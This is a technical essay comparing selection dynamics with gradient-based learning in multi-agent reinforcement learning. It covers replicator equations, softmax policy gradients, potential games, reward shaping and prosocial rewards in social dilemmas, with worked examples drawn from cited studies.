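The obvious objection to calling gradient descent a form of selection is that its variation is not random. Darwinian mutation is blind, and selection then sorts good variants from bad, whereas a gradient step points towards improvement before any sorting takes place. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation but sees little harm in including biased searches. He compares them to selective breeding, which meets the usual conditions for evolution even though it is artificial. The comparison is not very close, because a breeder chooses which animals become parents but the mutations in their offspring are still blind. Arthur offers the neural-network case mostly to stimulate ideas, and it is useful for little more than that.

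Grimmer's derivation is a stronger reply because mutation in it is entirely blind, and the gradient emerges from selection among the mutants. Grimmer also discusses an earlier result by Whitelam and colleagues, who showed that randomly mutating a neural network's weights and accepting or rejecting each mutation by its effect approximates gradient descent with added noise. The average can therefore move in a particular direction even when the underlying variation is random.

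But both results hold when the variants are close together. A spread-out population can have members on the far side of a dip in fitness, and these may multiply and take over. A learner that calculates its gradient at a single point has no variants there to select.

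## The view that optimisation and selection are different processes

Frank's formula covers both selection and gradient ascent, but it does not show whether the two would lead the same agents to the same strategies. Some researchers stress the difference. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a "fundamentally different approach" from imitation, in which agents copy others who do well, and adds that predictions based on imitation often disagree with behavioural experiments. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, similarly contrast reinforcement learning with genetic evolution, in which agents do not learn and the population changes because some replicate and others die. In their model, the population changes only because each agent adjusts its strategy.

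Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. Cross learners, for example, do not reproduce, but they still follow the replicator equation. Any argument that optimisation and selection really differ therefore has to be based on differences between their equations.

### The softmax policy gradient

Take an agent that keeps a score θᵢ for each action, chooses action i with the softmax probability xᵢ, and expects the payoff uᵢ from it. Its expected reward is ū = Σ xₖuₖ. If the agent raises θᵢ slightly, xᵢ rises in proportion to xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and every other probability xₖ falls in proportion to xᵢxₖ. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

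∂ū/∂θᵢ = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)uᵢ − xᵢ Σ xₖuₖ,

where the sum runs over the other actions. Collecting the terms gives

∂ū/∂θᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

The right-hand side is the replicator expression. As Bouteiller and colleagues observe, the gradient makes the same change to the scores that the replicator equation makes to the probabilities, and they suggest that one can view each gradient learner as an evolving population. But the agent acts on its probabilities, and these depend on the scores through the softmax. An action gains probability when its score rises faster than the average score, so

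dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − Σ xₖ²(uₖ − ū)].

Each payoff difference now carries an extra factor of the action's own probability.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and let x be the probability of the better one and D its payoff advantage. The better action's score rises at the rate x(1 − x)D and the other score falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at the rate 2x(1 − x)D. Under the softmax, x therefore rises at the rate 2x²(1 − x)²D. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, obtain the same expression for agents that learn from sampled rewards. After choosing action i and receiving a reward r, such an agent raises that action's score θᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ) and lowers the score of every other action j by αr xⱼ. A Cross learner makes the same changes directly to its probabilities.

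| Probability of the better action | Replicator, x(1 − x)D | Softmax gradient, 2x²(1 − x)²D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25D | 0.125D |
| 0.01 | 0.0099D | 0.0002D |

When an action's probability is 50%, the gradient learner is half as fast, which a larger learning rate would fix. At 1% it is about fifty times slower, and no single learning rate corrects both. Changing a rare action's score barely changes its probability. This also makes the gradient small, so the agent changes the score slowly.

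*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) recommends log-odds as the natural coordinates for the replicator equation, because the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff above the average. If one of two actions has probability x and a constant payoff advantage D, its log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), rise at rate D under the replicator equation and at 2x(1 − x)D under the softmax gradient. The second rate is close to zero when the action is rare. Setting D = 1 and integrating gives the time each process needs to bring the action back to 50%.

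| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

Making the action ten times rarer adds 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation, but eventually multiplies the time by ten under the gradient.

With two actions, optimisation and selection differ only in speed, and both make the action with the higher payoff more probable. With three actions, one process can raise an action's probability while the other lowers it. In the example below, action C has the highest payoff but the agent rarely chooses it.

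| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Payoff | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Rate of change, replicator | +0.168 | −0.190 | +0.022 |
| Rate of change, softmax gradient | +0.068 | −0.065 | −0.002 |

The gradient raises C's score, but it raises A's almost eight times as fast because A is much more common. The softmax then shifts probability from C to A. If the payoffs stayed fixed, C would recover once B had almost disappeared. In a game, the payoffs may change because the other agent will by then have responded to a learner that mostly plays A.

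### What slow recovery costs

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) tests a softmax gradient learner in a very simple changing environment. The learner plays matching pennies, winning 1 for a match and losing 1 otherwise, against an opponent that shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the payoff of every action in every round, so there is no sampling noise.

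They scored each learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action, here tails. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. The gradient learner's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though the researchers tuned its step size separately for each length of game. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, the gradient learner's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

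For example, suppose the learner is playing heads 98% of the time and each of the other actions 1% of the time when the opponent switches to tails. The learner's average payoff is then −0.98. With a learning rate of 1, and with multiplicative weights measured from the average payoff, the scores change as follows in one round.

| | Heads | Tails | Forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff after the switch | −1 | 1 | −1 |
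| Change in score, softmax gradient | −0.0196 | +0.0198 | −0.0002 |
| Change in score, multiplicative weights | −0.02 | +1.98 | −0.02 |

The score of tails rises by 2.0 relative to that of heads under multiplicative weights, and by 0.04 under the gradient. The gradient learner raises tails slowly because it rarely plays tails, and lowers heads slowly because heads makes up nearly all of its play and so earns almost exactly the average. The forfeit action's score hardly moves, so the gap between heads and forfeit narrows as heads falls, and the learner wastes probability on an action that has never won a round.

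A learner often faces this situation when it learns alongside others, because an action it has abandoned can become valuable again when the others change their behaviour. The extra factor matters much less in a task that stays the same.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. A neural network produces the scores from its parameters, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient asks how each parameter affects the probabilities and weights the answers by how far each action's payoff lies above the average. Neural Replicator Dynamics asks how each parameter affects the scores, and skips the softmax:

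- softmax policy gradient: change the parameters by η Σ (uᵢ − ū) ∇xᵢ;
- Neural Replicator Dynamics: change them by η Σ (uᵢ − ū) ∇θᵢ.

If the agent stores its scores directly and faces a single decision, the new rule adds η(uᵢ − ū) to each score. This is multiplicative weights, and in continuous time it is the replicator equation. If a network produces the scores, the rule computes the scores that this step would give, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared distance between the network's scores and those targets.

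The paper also derives the ordinary softmax gradient from a replicator step. The derivation applies the step to the probabilities, then moves the parameters a little way towards the result, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Both algorithms therefore use a replicator target. They differ in whether the target applies to the probabilities or the scores, and only applying it to the scores lets rare actions recover at the replicator's speed.

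The natural gradient offers another way to understand the change. Steepest ascent needs a measure of how large a step is. The ordinary gradient measures steps in scores, so raising a score by 1 counts as the same size of step whether it raises an action's probability from 50% to 73% or from 1% to 2.7%. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the agent's distribution of actions, so it allows larger score changes where they have little effect on that distribution. With two actions, this cancels a factor of x(1 − x) and leaves the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes that natural gradient ascent on softmax weights recovers the replicator equation, while ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it. Neural Replicator Dynamics applies the natural gradient to the softmax alone and the ordinary gradient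 to the rest of the network, which avoids the compute-intensive matrix inversion that a full natural gradient needs.

This result weakens the view that optimisation and selection are different processes, at least within one learner. The replicator equation and the softmax gradient are both forms of gradient ascent, and they differ because they measure the size of a step differently.

The choice of measure still matters in practice. Hennes and colleagues compared the two algorithms by how far play was from a Nash equilibrium, adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. The gap showed up in every game they tried:

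- In a biased rock-paper-scissors game, they followed both from 100 random starting points. The average policy under Neural Replicator Dynamics kept approaching the equilibrium, while the softmax gradient's average stopped improving some way off.
- They then changed the stakes of one matchup from 20 to 0 and back to 20, at intervals of 1,000 iterations. Neural Replicator Dynamics improved in all three phases, and the softmax gradient again levelled off.
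- In Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 distinct decision situations, they tried nine step sizes from 0.5 to 4 for each algorithm. Neural Replicator Dynamics came closer to equilibrium, and sooner.
- With small neural networks, they ran 40 random initialisations of each algorithm on two simplified poker games and a bidding game, and reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations. Neural Replicator Dynamics converged faster in all three and ended closer to equilibrium.

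These environments suit the new algorithm because completely reversing the rewards makes the worst action the best. The first three experiments also gave the learners exact payoffs for all actions, which an agent learning from experience does not have.

An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took must correct for how seldom it takes some actions, so it divides the reward by the action's probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this division makes the updates in Neural Replicator Dynamics much noisier. In the softmax policy gradient, the division is cancelled by an extra factor of the action's probability, which Neural Replicator Dynamics lacks.

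Suppose an agent has two actions and a learning rate of 0.01. It tries the action it plays 1% of the time and receives a reward of −1. The softmax gradient reduces the odds of that action by about 2%, while Neural Replicator Dynamics reduces them by about 63%. A single unlucky trial could therefore undo the advantage that Neural Replicator Dynamics gives to rare actions. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning also divides by the action's probability, so it can take oversized steps for the same reason.

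Morrill and colleagues proposed adding a constant between 0 and 1 to the probability before dividing, and never dividing by more than 1. A constant of 0 gives Neural Replicator Dynamics, and a constant of 1 gives something close to the softmax gradient. They tested the range on two single-agent tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 runs of 300,000 steps per setting. Constants close to 1 gave the best results. In the ball task, the algorithm was clearly less reliable with a constant of 0. In the pole task, the algorithm did substantially worse than the softmax gradient, and the constant made little difference. The comparison favoured the softmax gradient, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for that algorithm alone and used the same rate at every setting of the constant. Neither task included an opponent or a change in the rewards. Even so, the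 replicator equation is not simply the better learning rule, because its faster recovery from a change comes with more noise in the sampled version.

### Reweighting a population and moving its members

The difference goes deeper in a population, where no change to the softmax removes it. Suppose each agent's strategy is a number x between 0 and 1, such as its probability of cooperating, and let ρ(x) be the density of agents that use strategy x. If an agent with strategy x earns f(x) and the population average is f̄, selection changes the density by

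∂ρ(x)/∂t = ρ(x)[f(x) − f̄].

This is the replicator equation for a continuous range of strategies, which *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) uses in its comparison of selection and learning. It raises or lowers the density at each strategy separately, according to what that strategy earns. For agents that learn individually, let v(x) be the speed at which an agent with strategy x changes it. The density then follows the transport equation, also known as the continuity equation:

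∂ρ(x)/∂t = −∂[v(x)ρ(x)]/∂x.

The density at x rises when more agents move into the neighbourhood of x than out of it. Simple gradient learners move at a speed proportional to the slope of f. For softmax gradient learners, Russell and colleagues use the speed derived above, with its factor of 2x²(1 − x)². They added a term for noise and compared the resulting equation with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. The predicted and simulated distributions matched closely at a low learning rate and less well at higher ones.

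To see how the two equations differ, suppose that an agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and has two peaks. The lower peak is at x = 0.2, where an agent earns 1, and the higher is at x = 0.9, where it earns 2. Around each peak, the payoff falls by ten times the squared distance from it. Agent A plays 0.3 and agent B plays 0.8, and each represents half of a large population. The table shows what happens to them in one step of length 0.04.

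| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Payoff | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Slope of the payoff | −2 | +2 |
| After selection | 0.30, with a share of 49% | 0.80, with a share of 51% |
| After a gradient step | 0.22, with a share of 50% | 0.88, with a share of 50% |

Selection compares A with B and shifts the population towards B but leaves both strategies unchanged, while the gradient step improves both strategies without comparing them. If selection continues, everyone ends up playing 0.8 and earning 1.9, and nobody finds the peak at 0.9. If the agents follow their gradients instead, half of them settle on each peak, and the average payoff is 1.5. The agents on the lower peak stay there even though others earn twice as much, because any small change would lower their payoff.

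This contrast is often hard to see in one-round games. In the one-round donation game, an agent's payoff falls linearly as its own probability of cooperating rises, and the slope is the same for every agent, so both processes lead to defection. In a repeated game, the payoff is nonlinear and its slope depends on the partner's strategy, as it does for Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners.

### Reviving a lost strategy

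Without mutation, selection cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, however much it would earn, because the density ρ(x) multiplies the whole right-hand side of the selection equation. A finite population can lose a good strategy by chance if the last few agents using it all switch to others.

Gradient learners have a milder form of the same problem. They do not need anyone to copy, and the softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but they recover slowly from near-certain play. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 softmax gradient learners who met at random to play rock-paper-scissors. The agents' strategies wandered at first, but most eventually got stuck playing one action almost all the time, because their gradients there were nearly zero. The population ended up split into three roughly equal groups, one for each action. A few agents kept moving towards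 whichever action beat the largest group, which eventually made another group the largest.

Another family of equations, known as innovative dynamics, avoids both problems. The Brown-von Neumann-Nash equation, which dates from 1950, is

dxᵢ/dt = [uᵢ − ū]₊ − xᵢ Σ [uₖ − ū]₊,

where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Every action that earns more than the average gains probability in proportion to its advantage, and all actions give up probability in proportion to their own. The gain does not depend on xᵢ, so an action can grow from nothing. The Smith equation, which comes from research on traffic, compares the actions in pairs and moves probability from the worse action to the better one:

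dxᵢ/dt = Σ xₖ[uᵢ − uₖ]₊ − xᵢ Σ [uₖ − uᵢ]₊.

Its gain depends on how common the worse actions are, and not on how common the better one is. With two actions and an advantage of D = 1, the better action's probability changes at these rates:

| Probability | Replicator | Softmax gradient | Brown-von Neumann-Nash | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
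| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, built learning algorithms that follow these equations. Their agent keeps its most recent actions and rewards in a buffer and uses each action's average reward in the buffer in place of that action's payoff. They proved that, in two-player games, the path of learning approaches the corresponding equation as the buffer grows, provided the learning rate shrinks fast enough that the agent's policy barely changes while the buffer fills.

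They then had each algorithm play against itself in a rock-paper-scissors game whose stakes kept changing. One matchup began at six times the normal stakes. Its stakes fell gradually to normal between steps 300,000 and 900,000, and then those of a different matchup rose to six times normal and fell back. Both innovative algorithms followed the moving equilibrium, the Smith version faster and the Brown-von Neumann-Nash version more closely in the long run. A Cross learner had been circling the first equilibrium near the edge of the range of policies, and the change pushed it further towards the edge, where it almost stopped trying some actions. By step 2,100,000 it was doing worse than an agent that chose at random.

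The equations can revive a lost action because they use its true payoff, which an agent that never takes the action cannot observe. When an action is missing from the buffer, the algorithm sets its average reward to zero. In the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, everyone in an all-dove population earns 1. A hawk would earn 2, so the Brown-von Neumann-Nash equation brings hawks back at a rate of 1. The algorithm estimates hawk's payoff at 0, which is below the average of 1, so it never tries hawk. If every payoff were 3 lower, the algorithm would compare 0 with an average of −2 and try hawk immediately. The proof avoids this case by assuming that each action has a positive probability. Innovative dynamics therefore solve the problem of reviving a lost action only for agents that have another way to learn its payoff.

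### Copying agents that climb a gradient

The contrast between reweighting and moving might suggest that only a gradient learner can climb a slope. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, show how a population can do so by copying alone. Their agents could be small robots that have to reach a target speed together. Each has an adjustable setting, which serves as its policy, and a memory that averages how the robot has recently moved, from which it calculates a reward. When two agents meet, one teaches the other, and the student copies the teacher's policy and memory. Agent i becomes the teacher of agent n with probability

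½(1 + tanh[α(Rᵢ − Rₙ)]),

which is one half when their rewards R are equal and approaches 1 as agent i's advantage grows. Policies also change slightly at random, which the authors call mutation.

Starting from these individual rules, they derived an equation for the distribution φ(P) of policies. When copying depends only weakly on reward, it is

∂φ/∂t = k[R(P) − R̄]φ + m ∂²φ/∂P²,

where R(P) is the average reward of agents with policy P, R̄ is the population average, k sets the speed of teaching and m the amount of mutation. The first term is the replicator equation for a continuous range of strategies. If the policies follow a normal distribution, their mean μ and variance σ² obey

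dμ/dt = kσ² × (average slope of R).

The average policy moves up the gradient of the reward, although no agent calculates that gradient. Grimmer derived a similar result for populations that reproduce, where the variance also acts as the learning rate. The result also holds for agents that adapt without reproducing, which supports the first view.

Because selection depends on variance, copying changes nothing if all the agents have the same policy, whereas identical gradient learners would all change in the same way. Mutation keeps the variance above zero but also prevents the population from settling exactly on the best policy. For a reward with a single rounded peak, cutting the mutation rate to a hundredth of its value makes the final variance ten times smaller but the approach to the peak ten times slower.

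The theory also shows that selection may act on a different reward from the one the designer wrote down. In one model, the robots' speed is proportional to their policy and the target corresponds to a policy of 2, but robots with higher policies also move more erratically. This noise lowers their average reward, so the population settles below the target, at a policy of about 1.95 for one choice of noise and memory length. Simulations with 2,000 agents closely matched the prediction.

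How much this result supports the first view depends on what counts as learning. The agents improve only by copying, so selection is built into the rules and its appearance in the result is unsurprising. Jung and colleagues say that their agents "do not perform gradient-based optimization" and place the model closer to evolutionary algorithms than to standard machine learning. Their theory also leaves out the feature that makes hawk-dove a game, because a policy's reward does not depend on how common the other policies are. The result shows that selection can act like gradient ascent on average, but not that agents who each follow a gradient obey the replicator equation.

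Some systems use both processes. In population-based training, which Bouteiller and colleagues describe as evidence that the two can complement each other, each agent learns from its own rewards while an outer loop copies the most successful policies. The density of strategies then changes for both reasons at once:

∂ρ(x)/∂t = −∂[v(x)ρ(x)]/∂x + ρ(x)[f(x) − f̄].

For the population with two peaks, the first term moves agent A to 0.2 and agent B to 0.9. The second term then replaces A's strategy with B's. Every agent ends up on the higher peak and earns 2, which neither process achieved alone.

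## The view that reward design decides which strategy is learned

The view that reward design decides what agents learn rests on the fact that agents that copy each other and agents that follow a gradient both move towards behaviour that scores higher on some measure, and their designer can often choose that measure. The case is strongest when the reward makes one action dominant, meaning better than the alternatives whatever the other agents do. Defection is dominant in the one-round donation game, so the replicator equation and the softmax gradient both lead to it. If a designer changes the learning objective so that cooperating scores higher at every mix of cooperation and defection, both lead to cooperation, and the choice of update rule only affects how fast they get there.

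Many changes to the reward only make cooperation one of several possible outcomes, so the reward alone does not determine what the agents learn.

### Two prosocial rewards that create different games

Take the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and suppose that each agent maximises

(1 − w) × its own payoff + w × the other's payoff.

Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b, so it changes this objective by wb − (1 − w)c. The change is positive when w exceeds c/(b + c), which is one third here. Above this threshold, cooperation is dominant because the change does not depend on the other agent's action.

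Now suppose instead that each agent dislikes earning more than the other, and maximises

its own payoff − β × the amount by which it is ahead.

Economists call this advantageous inequity aversion, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues compare it to guilt in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 2 while the other earns −1, so it is ahead by 3 and its objective is 2 − 3β. Cooperating would have given it an objective of 1. It therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when β exceeds one third, the same threshold as before. Against a defector, it still prefers to defect, because neither action puts it ahead and so nothing is subtracted from its reward.

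The table shows both objectives with w and β set to 0.4.

| Agent's action, other's action | Payoff | Altruistic objective | Guilty objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The objectives differ only when the agent cooperates alone, but this creates two different games. For altruistic agents, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Guilty agents are in a kind of stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A guilty agent gains by cooperating only if the other agent cooperates with probability above 1/(3β), which is 83% here. Two guilty learners that both start at 50% will therefore learn to defect. A designer who tested them only from a cooperative start would wrongly conclude that guilt had solved the dilemma.

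### Why independent learners climb a potential

It is easier to predict where independent learners will go if their rewards form a potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ of everyone's actions records each agent's gain from changing its own action:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here uᵢ is agent i's reward, aᵢ and aᵢ′ are two of its actions, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others. The donation game is a potential game for selfish, altruistic and guilty agents alike, with these values of Φ:

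| | Total payoff | Φ, selfish | Φ, altruistic | Φ, guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| One cooperates | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain. Every change then raises Φ, so the agents can never return to an earlier combination of actions. There are finitely many combinations, so the agents must eventually stop, and they can only stop at a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential because the players can take turns switching to a winning action forever.

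A similar argument applies to gradient learners, even though they all update at once. The slope of an agent's expected reward with respect to its own scores equals the slope of the expected value of Φ. Together, the agents are therefore doing gradient ascent on the expected value of Φ, although none of them needs to compute it. If their steps are small enough, this expected value keeps rising.

However, Φ need not measure anything the designer wants. For selfish agents, Φ is highest when the total payoff is lowest, so they reliably reach the worst outcome. With the altruistic reward, Φ instead rises with the total payoff. With the guilty reward, Φ peaks at both the lowest and highest total payoffs and dips in between.

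Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea to Markov games, in which actions also change the state of the environment, such as the number of fish left in a lake. A Markov potential game has a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's long-run reward when that agent alone changes its policy. Having a separate potential for the game in each state is not enough. They proved that independent policy gradient learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

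In *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022) proved that softmax learners also converge to a Nash equilibrium. They assumed that the learners can reach every state under any policy, that the potential is bounded and that each agent's scores converge.

Convergence can still be extremely slow. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* that the softmax creates policies with a gradient of zero that are not equilibria, and their bound on the learning time contains a constant that can be arbitrarily large. This happens because, again, the softmax learner is slow to recover from near-certain play. With w = 0.4, cooperating beats defecting by 0.2 whatever the partner does, but an altruistic learner that starts by cooperating 0.1% of the time needs about 2,530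 units of time to reach 50%, compared with 35 under the replicator equation. In practice, such slow learning may be mistaken for a failure of the reward.

One remedy is to add a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows as any action's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, Chen et al.'s bound on the number of updates grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error roughly quadruples the bound. The penalty also keeps agents from choosing any single action with certainty, so they settle near an equilibrium and not exactly on it.

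### Altering rewards to create a potential game

If a game has no potential, a designer can change the rewards until it has one. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, do this in four steps:

1. List every combination of actions, and draw an arrow from one to another if a single agent can make that switch without losing.
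2. Group together all combinations that lie on a common loop of arrows.
3. Work along the arrows from group to group. A group with no incoming arrows gets the value 0. For any other group, add the gain on each incoming arrow to the value of the group it comes from, and take the largest result.
4. Pay every agent the value of the group that their actions fall in.

They generated 1,000 random games with two players and ten actions each, and simulated the replicator equation on the original and altered rewards. With the altered rewards, 96.6% of the games converged, compared with 8.6% with the original rewards in the same number of steps. Measured in the original payoffs, agents ended with slightly less under the altered rewards, 0.76 compared with 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random play would average about 0.5. In 1,000 games with three players and four actions each, 90.6% converged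 with the altered rewards and 11.8% with the original ones.

The algorithm provides stability but does not guarantee cooperation. In the donation game, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the algorithm gives both agents a reward of 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 if only one cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Lakheshar and Rezagholi prove that, in general, an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other agents do can never be part of an equilibrium of the altered game.

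In matching pennies, a single loop connects all four combinations of actions, so every reward becomes 0. The learners stay wherever they started, which counts as convergence although they have learned nothing. The algorithm also has to list every combination of actions, of which there are more than a million for ten agents with four actions each.

### Shaping rewards without changing the equilibria

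Designers often want to give learners hints without changing the problem they are solving. Reward shaping does this with a different kind of potential, a function Ψ that assigns a score to each state of the environment. When an agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The agent gains γΨ(s′) for entering a state and loses Ψ(s′) for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it also counts γ times as much, and the two cancel. Over an endless path, all that remains is −Ψ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so shaping never changes which policy an agent prefers.

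Devlin and Kudenko (2011) used this to prove, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several learners unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a converse, that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the equilibria of some games.

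Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first agent starts by choosing between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents receive 10 if their next actions match and -10 if they differ. They trained pairs of Q-learners with different extra rewards, using 100 runs of 100,000 episodes.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
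|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium, matching on the risky branch, 72% of the time |
| Shaping that favours matching | The best equilibrium, 100% of the time |
| Shaping that favours mismatching | The safe equilibrium |
| Flat bonuses for reaching the mismatched state | Mismatching, which is not an equilibrium of the original game |

Shaping that favoured mismatching never taught the agents to mismatch, but it steered them away from the best outcome. Devlin and Kudenko explain why by proving that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates include Ψ. In a game with several equilibria, these initial estimates can determine which one the agents reach. Shaping cannot make selfish agents cooperate in the one-round donation game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

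### Team rewards and difference rewards

If the designer cares only about the group's total, the obvious choice is to give every agent that total as its reward. Any change that raises one agent's reward then also helps the group. In the donation game, this team reward is equivalent to setting w to one half, which is well above the threshold.

A team reward also depends on what everyone else does, so an agent can hardly tell what effect its own actions had. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer proposed a remedy now usually called the difference reward. Each agent receives the team's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken some fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The subtracted amount does not depend on what the agent actually does, so changing its action changes its reward by the same amount as it changes the team's total.

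Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents who can work or stay idle. Alone, the first two produce 4 each and the third produces 1. Any two working together produce 3 more than the sum of their separate outputs, and all three together produce 14. The third agent's rewards are then:

| The other two agents | Team reward if it works | Team reward if it idles | Difference reward if it works | Difference reward if it idles |
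|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| One works | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither works | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the third agent's gain from working is the same under both rewards. But a learner does not know which row applies. Under the team reward, it may receive 11 on a day it idles and 8 on a day it works, and wrongly conclude that idling is better. Under the difference reward, working always earns a higher reward than idling.

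Calculating the difference reward requires working out what would have happened without each agent. When all three agents work, their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 although the team produced only 14. This does no harm if the rewards are only learning signals, but the designer could not pay them in full out of the team's earnings. A team reward also has practical drawbacks. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that it would require telling every router in a large network the throughput of the whole network at every step.

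### Guilt and envy in simulated worlds

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion with neural-network learners in two grid worlds, where five agents collect apples worth 1 each. In Cleanup, waste builds up and stops apples from growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clear it, for which they earn nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both, an agent can pay 1 to fine another agent 50. Each agent's objective at each step was

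rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, the sums run over the others, and e is a running total in which older rewards count for less. The weight α measures dislike of being behind, or envy, and β measures guilt.

Selfish learners did badly in both worlds. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. But it worked only if most of the population was guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the others. This fits the donation game, where a guilty agent cooperates only if the other agent is likely to cooperate too.

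Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to prevent overharvesting. In the one-round donation game, envy makes cooperation less attractive because a lone cooperator earns less than a defector. Harvest is different because an envious agent can fine those who take too much. The fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

Delaying the guilt or envy signal removed its benefit. Inequity aversion therefore seems to work partly by penalising greedy behaviour immediately, long before the apples run out. This makes restraint easier to learn, which is a different effect from changing the agents' ultimate goals.

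In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) compared altruistic and inequity-averse rewards using a more recent policy gradient method, with eight runs for each. In their Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 points each. Selfish agents never pulled the lever and earned nothing, while agents that also valued the others' rewards reached the best possible total of 17.

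Their version of Cleanup shows why a reward shouldn't be judged by the total alone. The altruistic reward produced the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent earned nothing. Two agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing.

A strong guilt penalty failed in a different way, by making the agents stop eating. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner will soon have plenty to eat. Mohamed and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the comparison. Each agent then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the total was only about 12% below that of the altruistic agents. But when agents could see only part of the map, this correction made cooperation collapse. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness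 Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also uses a forward-looking reward, combining altruism with fairness, and reports better cooperation in two such dilemmas.

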